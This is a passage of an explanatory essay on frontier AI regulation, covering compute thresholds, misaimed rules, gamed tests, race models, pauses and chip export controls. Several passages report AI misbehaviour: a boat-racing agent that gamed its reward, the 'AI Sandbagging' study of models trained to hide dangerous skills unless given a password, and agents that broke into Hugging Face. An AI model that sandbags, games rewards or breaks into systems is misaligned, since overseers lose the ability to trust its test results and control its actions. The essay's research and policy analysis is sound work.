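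Both models are about how quickly AI spreads through the economy, while rules on frontier AI mostly concern what a few developers build, test and release. Those developers can gather evidence by testing a model before anyone else uses it. But a government learns from the tests only if it can see the results, so if it waits two years without a disclosure rule, it could know little more than it did at the start.

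## How do rules end up aimed at the wrong thing?

The case for acting early depends heavily on whether a rule is well aimed. Legislators often can't measure what they want to prevent, so they regulate something they can measure instead. A town that wants people to drive safely sets a speed limit. Some careful drivers break it on empty roads and some reckless drivers stay under it, but police can enforce a speed limit, and they could hardly enforce an order to drive safely.

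*The Governance Misspecification Problem* (Winter and Bullock, 2024) argues that a rule based on a measurable stand-in for its purpose fails when meeting the stand-in doesn't achieve the purpose. The term "misspecification" comes from AI safety research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would earn them by finishing the course. Instead, it drove in tight circles, repeatedly collecting the same bonuses while crashing into other boats and occasionally catching fire.

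A rule is overinclusive if it covers things that its purpose gives no reason to cover. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, the first in the United States, defined them so broadly that it covered any car whose computers could briefly take control. That included many new models with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write another. An underinclusive rule leaves out things that it ought to cover, and companies or governments can then exploit the gap. Some mismatch is unavoidable in a rule that people can follow. Every speed limit, for example, forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving.

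### Two rules that missed

Around 1990, American record companies feared that digital tape would let people make perfect copies of music at home. Congress settled the dispute with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. People could copy music for themselves, but manufacturers of digital recorders had to pay a royalty on each machine and make it block copies of copies. Winter and Bullock explain that Congress expected the digital audio tape recorder to become a standard household appliance and wrote long, detailed definitions around it. The Act's definition of a "digital musical recording" left out anything stored on an object that also held computer programs, such as a hard drive. This exclusion was partly sensible, because a music royalty might otherwise have fallen on every home computer.

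Digital tape never caught on with the public. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia began selling the Rio, a pocket player that copied MP3 files from a computer, and the record industry sued. A federal appeals court ruled that the Rio fell outside the Act, because it copied only from hard drives and so never copied a "digital musical recording". The judges acknowledged that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any manufacturer could avoid the royalty by passing the music through a computer. But they thought the wording left them no choice.

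The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also had a gap in its wording. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth", but an object is in orbit only after it has circled the Earth at least once. The Soviet Union was developing a missile that entered an orbital path, then braked and fell on its target before completing a circuit. The missile could approach from the south, while American warning radars watched for attacks over the Arctic, so it gave the Soviet Union a possible advantage in a first strike without breaking the treaty. The United States extended its warning system, and in 1979 the two governments signed an agreement that explicitly banned "fractional orbital missiles". The US Senate never ratified it, though the Soviet Union had retired the missiles by 1983.

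Congress had picked the wrong machine, and the treaty's drafters had left a loophole for a rival that was looking for one. Rules on AI face both problems. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia redesigned two of its best chips to stay within the limits. The Commerce Department took a year to restrict the new versions.

### An AI law written for a different kind of AI

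The European Commission made a mistake like Congress's in its first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on high-risk ones, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. It had no rules for general-purpose models, although OpenAI's GPT-3 was already nearly a year old. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and people could use it for almost anything.

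Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that many existing AI rules assume a system that predicts one thing. If a system predicts whether borrowers will repay, testers know what to measure and which inputs to try, and others can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task, so a good test score may reveal little about what it will do for a particular user. Regulators who want one rule for all such models therefore rely on technical properties such as size and training compute. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance" and recommend regulating particular uses instead.

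Their advice suits hiring and lending well, but it would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Those agents had no customers yet, so there was no customer use for a regulator to restrict. EU negotiators added duties for general-purpose models before they agreed on the final text in December 2023. To decide which models were dangerous enough for the heaviest duties, they set a threshold for the number of computing operations used in training.

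### Why 10^25 and 10^26?

The United States had already tried limiting access to computing power by counting operations. In 1991 it restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second, to keep hostile states from using them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. Ordinary computers soon approached the limit. Officials raised it repeatedly, and by the end of 2000 it was 85,000 million, 436 times the original figure. By then anyone could get around the controls by linking many cheap computers, but a limit of this kind stayed in force until 2006.

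Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the laws on AI give no reason for their compute thresholds. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10^26 operations, which no deployed model had reached, so it applied only to future models. The EU chose 10^25, and the Commission explained that this captured GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. Officials in both places seem to have set their thresholds near the compute used to train the largest models of the time, though nobody had shown that models become dangerous at either level.

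California and New York later adopted 10^26, and the EU was still using 10^25 in October 2026, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026).

There is no official count of the models above either line. Epoch AI lists 33 above 10^25, but its list stops in mid-2025. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's line in the coming months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects between 103 and 306 models above it by the end of 2028, with a middle estimate of 165.

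The first model known to have used more than 10^26 operations of training compute was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. Because of numbers like these, Dickinson and Frazier warned in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025) that rules meant for a few extreme cases would end up covering ordinary ones.

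In December 2026, however, Anthropic unexpectedly disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used no more than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably fewer, even counting the later stages of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the figures. A reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. But the company's statement included models that had advanced the frontier, so California's threshold may miss some of the models it was meant to cover.

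Two months earlier, the investor David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft federal bill for setting its threshold at 10^25. He said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). No single threshold avoids both covering too many companies and leaving out too many models. Raising it to 10^26 would meet Sacks's objection for a while, but it would also leave out most of the Claude models released in 2026.

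### Why training compute is becoming a worse guide to danger

The biggest reason is that developers keep finding better algorithms. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 would take 10^26 ÷ 2^4.5, or about 4.4 × 10^24, three years later. A developer could then build a model as capable as the ones Biden's order was meant to cover without reaching even the EU's lower threshold.

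Computing also gets cheaper, so smaller companies can afford to cross a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put the computing cost of a 10^26-operation training run at about $70 million. They cite evidence that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, which would bring the cost down to about $18 million in four years. Winter and Bullock predicted that, for these two reasons, any compute threshold would soon cover both too much and too little.

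Distillation lets a developer get much of a large model's ability with far less training, by teaching a small model to imitate the large one's answers. Suppose that a model with 400 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens for a student with 8 billion parameters. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six:

- Writing the answers: 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion = 8 × 10^23 operations.
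- Training the student: 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion = 4.8 × 10^22 operations.

The total is about 8.5 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold, including those used to produce the training data, which developers are supposed to count under the AI Act's preamble. The student will be worse than its teacher at many things but may come close at the skills the developer selected.

A model can also become more capable after training if it spends more computation on each answer, as reasoning models do. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold counts training compute and that none attaches a duty to computation during use. Soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, Dean Ball suggested in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that such models might fall below the legal thresholds. Ball also noted that,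 18 months after GPT-4's release, some models with 8 billion parameters already matched the original version on important tests.

More training does not reliably make a model more dangerous either. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

### Compute as a first filter

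Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism but still defend thresholds. Training compute predicts a model's loss (how badly it guesses the next piece of text), loss predicts capability, and capability predicts danger. Each link is imperfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". For illustration, if each link had a correlation of 0.8 and each quantity depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and danger would be 0.8^3, or about 0.5.

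They therefore want regulators to use compute only to decide which models to examine more closely, and then to use tests to decide what precautions a developer must take. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a pollutant exceeds a set concentration before it begins a full study. A crude measure is tolerable if it has few direct consequences, and notifying a regulator about a harmless model is a small burden for a company.

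Compute is also harder to game than a test score. A developer that cuts compute while using the same algorithms gets a worse model, but it might lower the model's score on a particular test without losing much real ability.

Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, still thinks thresholds are likely to fail. She gives several examples of small models outperforming much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which beat BLOOM with 4.5% as many parameters. She also points out that laws do not specify precisely which operations count. She recommends a threshold that moves each year to cover a fixed share of new models, combined with an index of several measures of risk. A moving threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable, but developers could not be sure in advance whether a model would be covered. A fixed share would also leave out many dangerous models if most new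 models became dangerous.

The first-filter argument is a good defence of thresholds that catch too many models, but a weaker defence of thresholds that miss dangerous ones, because a model below the line never gets a closer look. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and danger to weaken gradually, and they advised regulators to count only the compute used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. At the time, fine-tuning usually added about 1%. Developers now put much more compute into reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results, so that advice is outdated. A simple filter followed by proper tests is still a sound approach, as long as regulators can also examine models below the threshold.

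Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above that threshold can argue that it doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. In February 2026 it listed a review of the threshold among its priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But two months later Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, even though experts and EU governments had asked for one.

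Winter and Bullock recommend reviewing rules often, updating them quickly, and stating the law's purpose in its text so that courts can interpret the stand-in sensibly. They concede that agencies often treat reviews as paperwork and that there is little evidence on whether statements of purpose work.

### What could replace it?

Legislators have several other measures to choose from, and each has its own blind spot.

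| What triggers the rule | Main advantage over training compute | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Easy to check, and spares small firms | A small firm with a dangerous model |
| Tested capability | Much closer to the actual danger | Danger during training, and skills the tests fail to bring out |
| Number of users | Shows how many people a failure could affect | Models that a company uses only internally |
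| Pretraining loss | Reflects better algorithms as well as more compute | Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use |
| A company's spending on AI research | Covers internal models and the company's overall conduct | Cheap copies, and thieves who steal a finished model |

Loss became a serious candidate measure in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on common limits based on it and other measures. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea and published the company's loss figures, but Kaplan (2026) warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could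 therefore have very different abilities.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating the company itself. The trigger could be a company's annual spending on AI research, and the duties would cover how it manages its work as a whole. This seems the best option for dangers that arise inside the largest developers, since nobody has to decide which experimental models the rules cover. It would do little to stop a small group from misusing a distilled copy of a model. None of the triggers in the table handles that case well, which is a reason to also rely on defences outside the AI industry, such as screening DNA orders.

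### The right companies but the wrong duties

Even if a law covers exactly the right developers, what it asks of them may not reduce the danger. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examine four popular proposals and find that each could miss its goal:

- Disclosure may demand information that nobody can collect. For example, a duty to label AI-written text assumes a reliable way to mark it, and researchers dispute whether one exists. An agency also needs experts who can check what companies tell it.
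- Registration may use criteria that do not track risk. Officials could face too many entries to examine, while the developers they most want to find stay away.
- Licensing requires a standard for a safe model that holds whatever people use it for, and an agency able to supervise the licensees. It may also protect established companies from competition.
- Auditing can be effective, but it is expensive. Auditors need agreed criteria to judge a model against, and they must stay independent of the companies they examine.

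Guha and colleagues' main example is biological weapons. In 2023 researchers at MIT reported that in one hour students had used chatbots to gather information about making a pandemic virus. Guha and colleagues found much the same information on Wikipedia. If they are right, restricting language models would remove little of the danger, and governments might achieve more by controlling laboratories and suppliers of materials.

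Newer models are skilled enough at virology that the comparison with Wikipedia is out of date, but the 2025 trial with beginners suggests that practical work remained a major obstacle. The advice about suppliers has therefore held up better than the argument that chatbots add little.

Guha and colleagues also warn that the goals of regulation conflict. For example, publishing a model's weights lets outsiders inspect it but also lets anyone remove its safeguards. Legislators who want a bill to provide both openness and security have to specify which takes priority. The researchers chose to leave politics out of their analysis, and they admit that a clumsy rule may be the only one a legislature will pass. Two of them, Bommasani and Cuéllar, later worked on the California Report, which recommended disclosure despite these difficulties.

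### When a test becomes a target

Basing rules on capability tests instead of compute has its own problem, Goodhart's law, which Hooker words as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Volkswagen, for example, programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleanly until it was over. In 2015 US regulators announced that, on the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

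AI developers can improve a test score without cheating so openly. They can train on material that resembles the questions, or test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. A 2025 study, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on a popular ranking site before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the best score would average about two standard deviations above the true level.

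Safety tests can also create the opposite incentive. If a high score on a test of hacking skill brings extra duties, a developer gains when its model scores low. The developer can make little effort to bring out what the model can do, or it could train the model to hide the skill. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues trained models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge unless the user supplied a password, while keeping their general performance largely intact. A tester without the password would conclude that such a model was safer than it was.

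Regulators can make tests harder to game by keeping the questions secret, changing them often and giving outside testers enough access to fine-tune a model themselves. These precautions cost money, and changing the questions makes scores harder to compare over time. They are still worth having because developers will study a test much more closely once a law depends on it.

### Banning recursive self-improvement

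Some advocates want governments to pause or ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) points out that governments would first have to define it. Lorica asks whether a ban would cover a programmer who uses an AI agent to improve the software that trains a model, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best result. Lorica is sceptical of new regulation and thinks the odds of an AI catastrophe are fairly low, but someone who feared a catastrophe would need answers to the same questions.

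A law could define its target by activity and forbid companies to use AI in AI research. This rule would be easy to understand but far too broad, since it would ban the coding assistants that AI researchers use every day. Lorica suggests separating one-off improvements from those that improve how later improvements are made, but a faster training program can be both.

Legislators could instead base the threshold on how much AI speeds up research, as Anthropic did when it set one at a doubling. But METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up varied so much with the method that a company and its regulator could disagree in good faith about whether the company had broken the law. They could also measure the speed-up only after it had happened.

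A rule could also define the offence by whether people oversee the work. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Most people in the debate could agree with this, but it leaves open how much oversight is enough. For example, an employee who approves hundreds of AI-written changes an hour provides little real oversight.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, avoid part of the problem by limiting the computing power used to make models more capable. Companies would log every job on their chips and disclose the share used this way. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Dean and Larsen think basic logs would be too easy to manipulate, but estimate that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Someone would still have to decide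 which research makes models more capable. For example, a tool that finds a model's mistakes can make the model safer and also provide the training signal for a stronger one.

Lorica considers a narrower rule more practical, at least in principle. It would require companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop its successor. Legislators would not have to define recursive self-improvement, but they would have to decide who sets the criteria and who judges whether the model has passed. Lorica doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough.

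## Can a safety rule increase the danger?

A badly aimed rule may only waste money, but a rule can also make a catastrophe more likely. It might push dangerous work to places that take less care, make developers race harder, hold back progress that then comes in a sudden jump, or convince people that a danger has gone when it is only hidden. A clumsy rule can also provoke a backlash that defeats better rules. The evidence for some of these causal claims is much stronger than for others.

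### Work that moves out of reach

If a government rule stops some dangerous work, part of that work may move elsewhere and continue with fewer precautions. Let *r* be the share that moves, and *m* how many times as dangerous it becomes. The rule increases the total danger if *r* × *m* is greater than 1. For example, if a quarter of the work moves, the rule backfires only if that work becomes more than four times as dangerous.

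Nobody has measured *r* for AI. Economists have estimated it for climate policy, where a carbon price in one country can push factories into another. In 2014 Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion combined the results of many such models and found that on average about 14% of the emissions saved would reappear abroad. At that rate, a safety rule would increase the danger only if moving made AI work more than about seven times as dangerous. But AI models are easier to copy than steelworks are to move, so the share could be much higher for AI.

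Whether a safety rule increases the danger also depends on how far behind the unregulated developers are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the benchmark scores of models that anyone can download and finds when a publicly available closed model first matched them. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

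Three months is probably near the low end. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's figure of about four months for the average gap. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on benchmarks with secret questions, which developers can't train for. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

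A law that delayed American developers by more than three months would put a Chinese model in front if Chinese developers kept up their pace. But they would probably slow down too, because they learn a good deal from the American leaders by reading about their methods and distilling their models.

A ban on publishing model weights would be easier to get around. According to Mozilla, Washington debated one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If the United States had banned American open-weight models in December, a criminal could still have downloaded Kimi, which was about three months ahead of Ergo. The ban would have hindered law-abiding American researchers more than it hindered the criminal.

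Governments can limit displacement by regulating what companies sell instead of where they work. The EU's AI Act applies to any model on the European market, wherever the developer built it. Companies that dislike European rules have so far been more likely to withhold products than to move laboratories. In July 2024, for example, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Displacement is therefore a serious objection to bans on things people can easily copy, but a weak one to reporting duties that cost far less than losing a large market.

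### How information can make a race more dangerous

Even if no developers move, a rule can change how hard they compete. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

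A team scores 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

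Suppose everyone knows everyone else's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can't be any safer than that without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

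Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, have less reason to cut safety. They can't tell whether a small cut would win the race, but it would certainly make their AI more dangerous if they won. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
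|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The danger here rises with the number of rivals and the enmity between them. More information also raises it, except that when enmity is low and capability matters little, it is safer for teams to know everyone's position than only their own. Merging teams would usually reduce the danger, though it would also concentrate power.

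The model suggests that a safety rule could backfire in two ways. A transparency rule that made companies publish exactly how capable their AI systems were could show the leader that a rival was close behind. A rule that slowed only the leader would shrink its lead. With an enmity of 1, cutting the lead from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 70%. But the model doesn't include a government, and a law that set a minimum safety level for all teams would prevent both effects.

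The teams also choose only once, so they cannot agree to slow down and then watch whether the others do. When developers can respond to one another over time, secrecy may be the greater danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that shared a risk of disaster and found that hidden capabilities made it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. This makes sense, because a firm has little reason to hold back if its rival could be cheating.

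The value of information therefore depends on whether developers are only competing or also trying to restrain one another. A regulator could get much of the benefit of both secrecy and openness by examining capabilities in confidence and publishing only whether each company kept to the agreed limits.

### When penalties help and when they hurt

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when a government should penalise careless development. In its model, two developers race for a large prize over a number of rounds. A careful developer pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1. A careless one pays nothing and moves faster, at speed *s*, but may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Developers tend to copy whoever does best, so the more successful behaviour spreads.

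When the race is short, the final prize matters much more than the earnings along the way. Two careless developers finish *s* times as fast as two careful ones, but they risk losing their winnings in a disaster with probability *p*. Both are better off being careful if *s* × (1 − *p*) < 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. But a careless developer can take the whole prize from a careful one, so carefulness spreads without outside help only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

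At a speed of 1.5, the limits are about 33% and 78%:

- Below a 33% risk of disaster, penalties do harm, because both developers gain from moving fast.
- Between 33% and 78%, penalties help, because developers will be careless although they would all do better by being careful.
- Above 78%, developers are careful anyway, so penalties change nothing.

The upper limit rises with more competitors, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them is careless and wins. But in a long race, where the prize is far away, everyday earnings matter more and careful developers tend to do well without help. Under some combinations of risk and monitoring, encouraging careful developers to take more risks is even the better policy in the model.

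A 33% threshold would be reckless for catastrophic AI risk, because the model includes only the racers' gains and losses. If a disaster also causes outsiders losses worth *h* times the prize, the lower limit in a short race becomes (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *h*). It falls from 33% to 3% when *h* is 10, and to about 0.3% when *h* is 100. The upper limit stays the same, because developers still base their decisions on their own losses. For catastrophic harms, the model therefore supports penalties over almost the whole range in which companies would be careless.

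A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), compared penalties that slow careless developers with rewards that speed up careful ones. It found that a penalty that works well at medium risk also suppresses useful innovation at low risk. In several of its scenarios, rewards made careful developers faster without that drawback.

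A regulator who doesn't know how high the risk is could use voluntary commitments instead. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can promise to be careful, and only those who break the promise are penalised. Developers who openly refused to promise faced no penalty, but the others stopped being careful when racing against them, so refusing brought no advantage. Developers who openly took risks came to dominate when the risk was low, while those who promised and punished cheats came to dominate when it was medium. It made little difference whether rivals or an outside institution imposed the penalty.

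The result depends on efficient punishment, because without it, developers who promised safety and then ignored it survived in the model. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make it binding. On this model, a penalty for breaking the promises matters more than forcing every company to sign. But that advice also assumes that a company that openly refuses to be careful endangers mainly itself, which isn't true if the risk is to everyone.

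Both *Racing to the Precipice* and the models by Han's group assume that there is one big prize and that carelessness makes a team faster. If customers pay more for reliable AI, the conflict between speed and safety is milder than in the models. All teams in the models also share the same view of how risk depends on safety. In practice, the developer that most underestimates the danger may set the pace.

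There has been little experimental testing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but carried a growing chance of a setback. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful if the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, but found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either.

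After a rival chose the unsafe option, a player's odds of doing the same were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, and players in a game may not behave like AI companies. Still, the results are a reason to worry about a rule that binds only one competitor.

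### A jump after a pause

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that even a pause intended to make AI safer would make it more dangerous. Belrose expected safety research to enter a "winter", because researchers would have no new models on which to test their ideas, and plausible but false theories would become accepted. Meanwhile, chips and better algorithms would accumulate, so progress would resume with a jump. *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate at the time, argues that gradual progress is safer because it lets people find and fix problems in fairly simple systems before they face much more powerful ones.

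As a rough illustration, suppose the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. Algorithms could then become eight times more efficient during a two-year pause. If a dollar also buys twice as many operations by the end of the pause, the first big training run afterward could have 16 times the effective compute of the last one before it, at the same cost.

This is close to a worst case. It assumes that research on algorithms continues at full speed, although much of it needs large experiments that a pause could also restrict. Companies would also have less reason to buy chips they weren't allowed to use. And a government could end the pause gradually. If it let effective compute double every three months, the sixteenfold increase would take a year. Belrose's objection is therefore strongest against a pause that limits only the largest training runs and then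 ends on a fixed date.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides past pauses into those that people soon lifted and those that became permanent bans. Its first group includes the pause on some genetic engineering experiments that biologists adopted voluntarily in 1974. The biologists resumed work under rules that required stricter containment for more dangerous experiments, and the US authorities relaxed those rules as experience grew. No dangerous jump in capabilities followed, but biologists had no equivalent of the AI chips that could accumulate during a pause and be put to use when it ended.

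Some critics answered that a pause would only be a stop-gap until countries agreed on international rules. Belrose replied that they could not assume countries would agree, and opposed a global pause as well. A reader of Belrose's essay thought the question depended entirely on whether other countries would join. Astral Codex Ten points out that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a partial pause, so poor enforcement would hurt them rather than less careful developers.

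Belrose was right that safety researchers learn a lot from new models. But Belrose's argument against a pause assumes that the alternative is steady, gradual progress, and METR's finding that one leading company had doubled its pace weakens the case for carrying on. The argument is still good against a short, unilateral pause, but it doesn't settle whether there should be an enforced international pause that countries lift in stages.

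### Hidden models and passed tests

Rules that apply only when a company releases a model give it a reason to delay the release. The company can still use the model for its own research, where outsiders see less of it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another economic model of the AI race, assumes that internal capabilities create risk only after a delay, when the company deploys them. The Hugging Face break-in showed that internal models can do damage before they are deployed. Legislators can reduce the incentive to hide models by applying the rules to training and internal use as well as release.

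The clearest example of concealment is the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. The treaty had no inspectors to find it. This shows that a ban without verification can give false comfort, but it does not show that the treaty caused the expansion. Without the treaty, other countries might also have built biological weapons.

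A passed test can mislead people even when nobody cheats. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 6 of them. If companies treat the models that pass as they would have without the test, the test removes 60% of the danger. But suppose a pass makes companies confident enough to give a model three times as much freedom to act, and the danger grows in proportion. The 4 remaining dangerous models then do as much harm as 12 would have done without the test, which is more than the original 10. In this example, the test increases the danger if companies give the models that pass more than two and a half times as much freedom.

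Evidence from other fields suggests that people rarely react that strongly. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers in safer cars drove more dangerously, which cancelled out the benefit. Later, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American seat-belt laws and found that the laws saved lives without making people drive noticeably worse.

Official approval of a complex machine may be a closer parallel. US regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the assessment to Boeing. They let it keep flying after a crash in 2018, until a second crash five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

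The companies see reassurance as one purpose of audits. At the White House event for the accord, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need for public confidence that the technology worked as intended, Open Magazine reported. That confidence is useful only if it is justified. An evaluator can help by reporting what a test could not rule out, as METR did in its reviews of Anthropic, since a simple pass mark omits this information.

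### The case of chip export controls

US controls on selling AI chips to China involve most of these mechanisms, and they have been in force long enough to provide some evidence. Researchers helped make the case for them. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. One of its analysts, Saif Khan, showed in a series of papers that companies in the United States and a few allied countries dominated the supply of machinery for making advanced chips, and he argued for controlling its export. In 2021 an official commission on AI and national security recommended keeping China at least two generations behind in chip-making.

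Khan and the centre's founding director, Jason Matheny, later worked in the Biden White House. This fits Dafoe's idea that research matters mainly through the people it trains. But the US government was moving in this direction before they arrived, since the Trump administration had restricted chip supplies to Huawei.

The government announced the main controls in October 2022, to limit China's military modernisation, weapons development and surveillance. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe was not the main aim, but many people concerned about that risk supported the controls, hoping that a longer lead would give American developers time to be careful.

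Some evidence suggests that the controls slowed Chinese companies. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese companies have also worked hard to get around the rules. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that would be roughly a million chips.

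The gap between the models has not grown, however. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the best closed models when it came out in January 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Nobody knows how the gap would have developed without the controls, and Chinese models might have taken the lead. But the controls have not secured a long lead in released models.

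The evidence that the controls encouraged substitutes is stronger, partly because American policy kept changing. The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The administration later approved sales of the much more powerful H200. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

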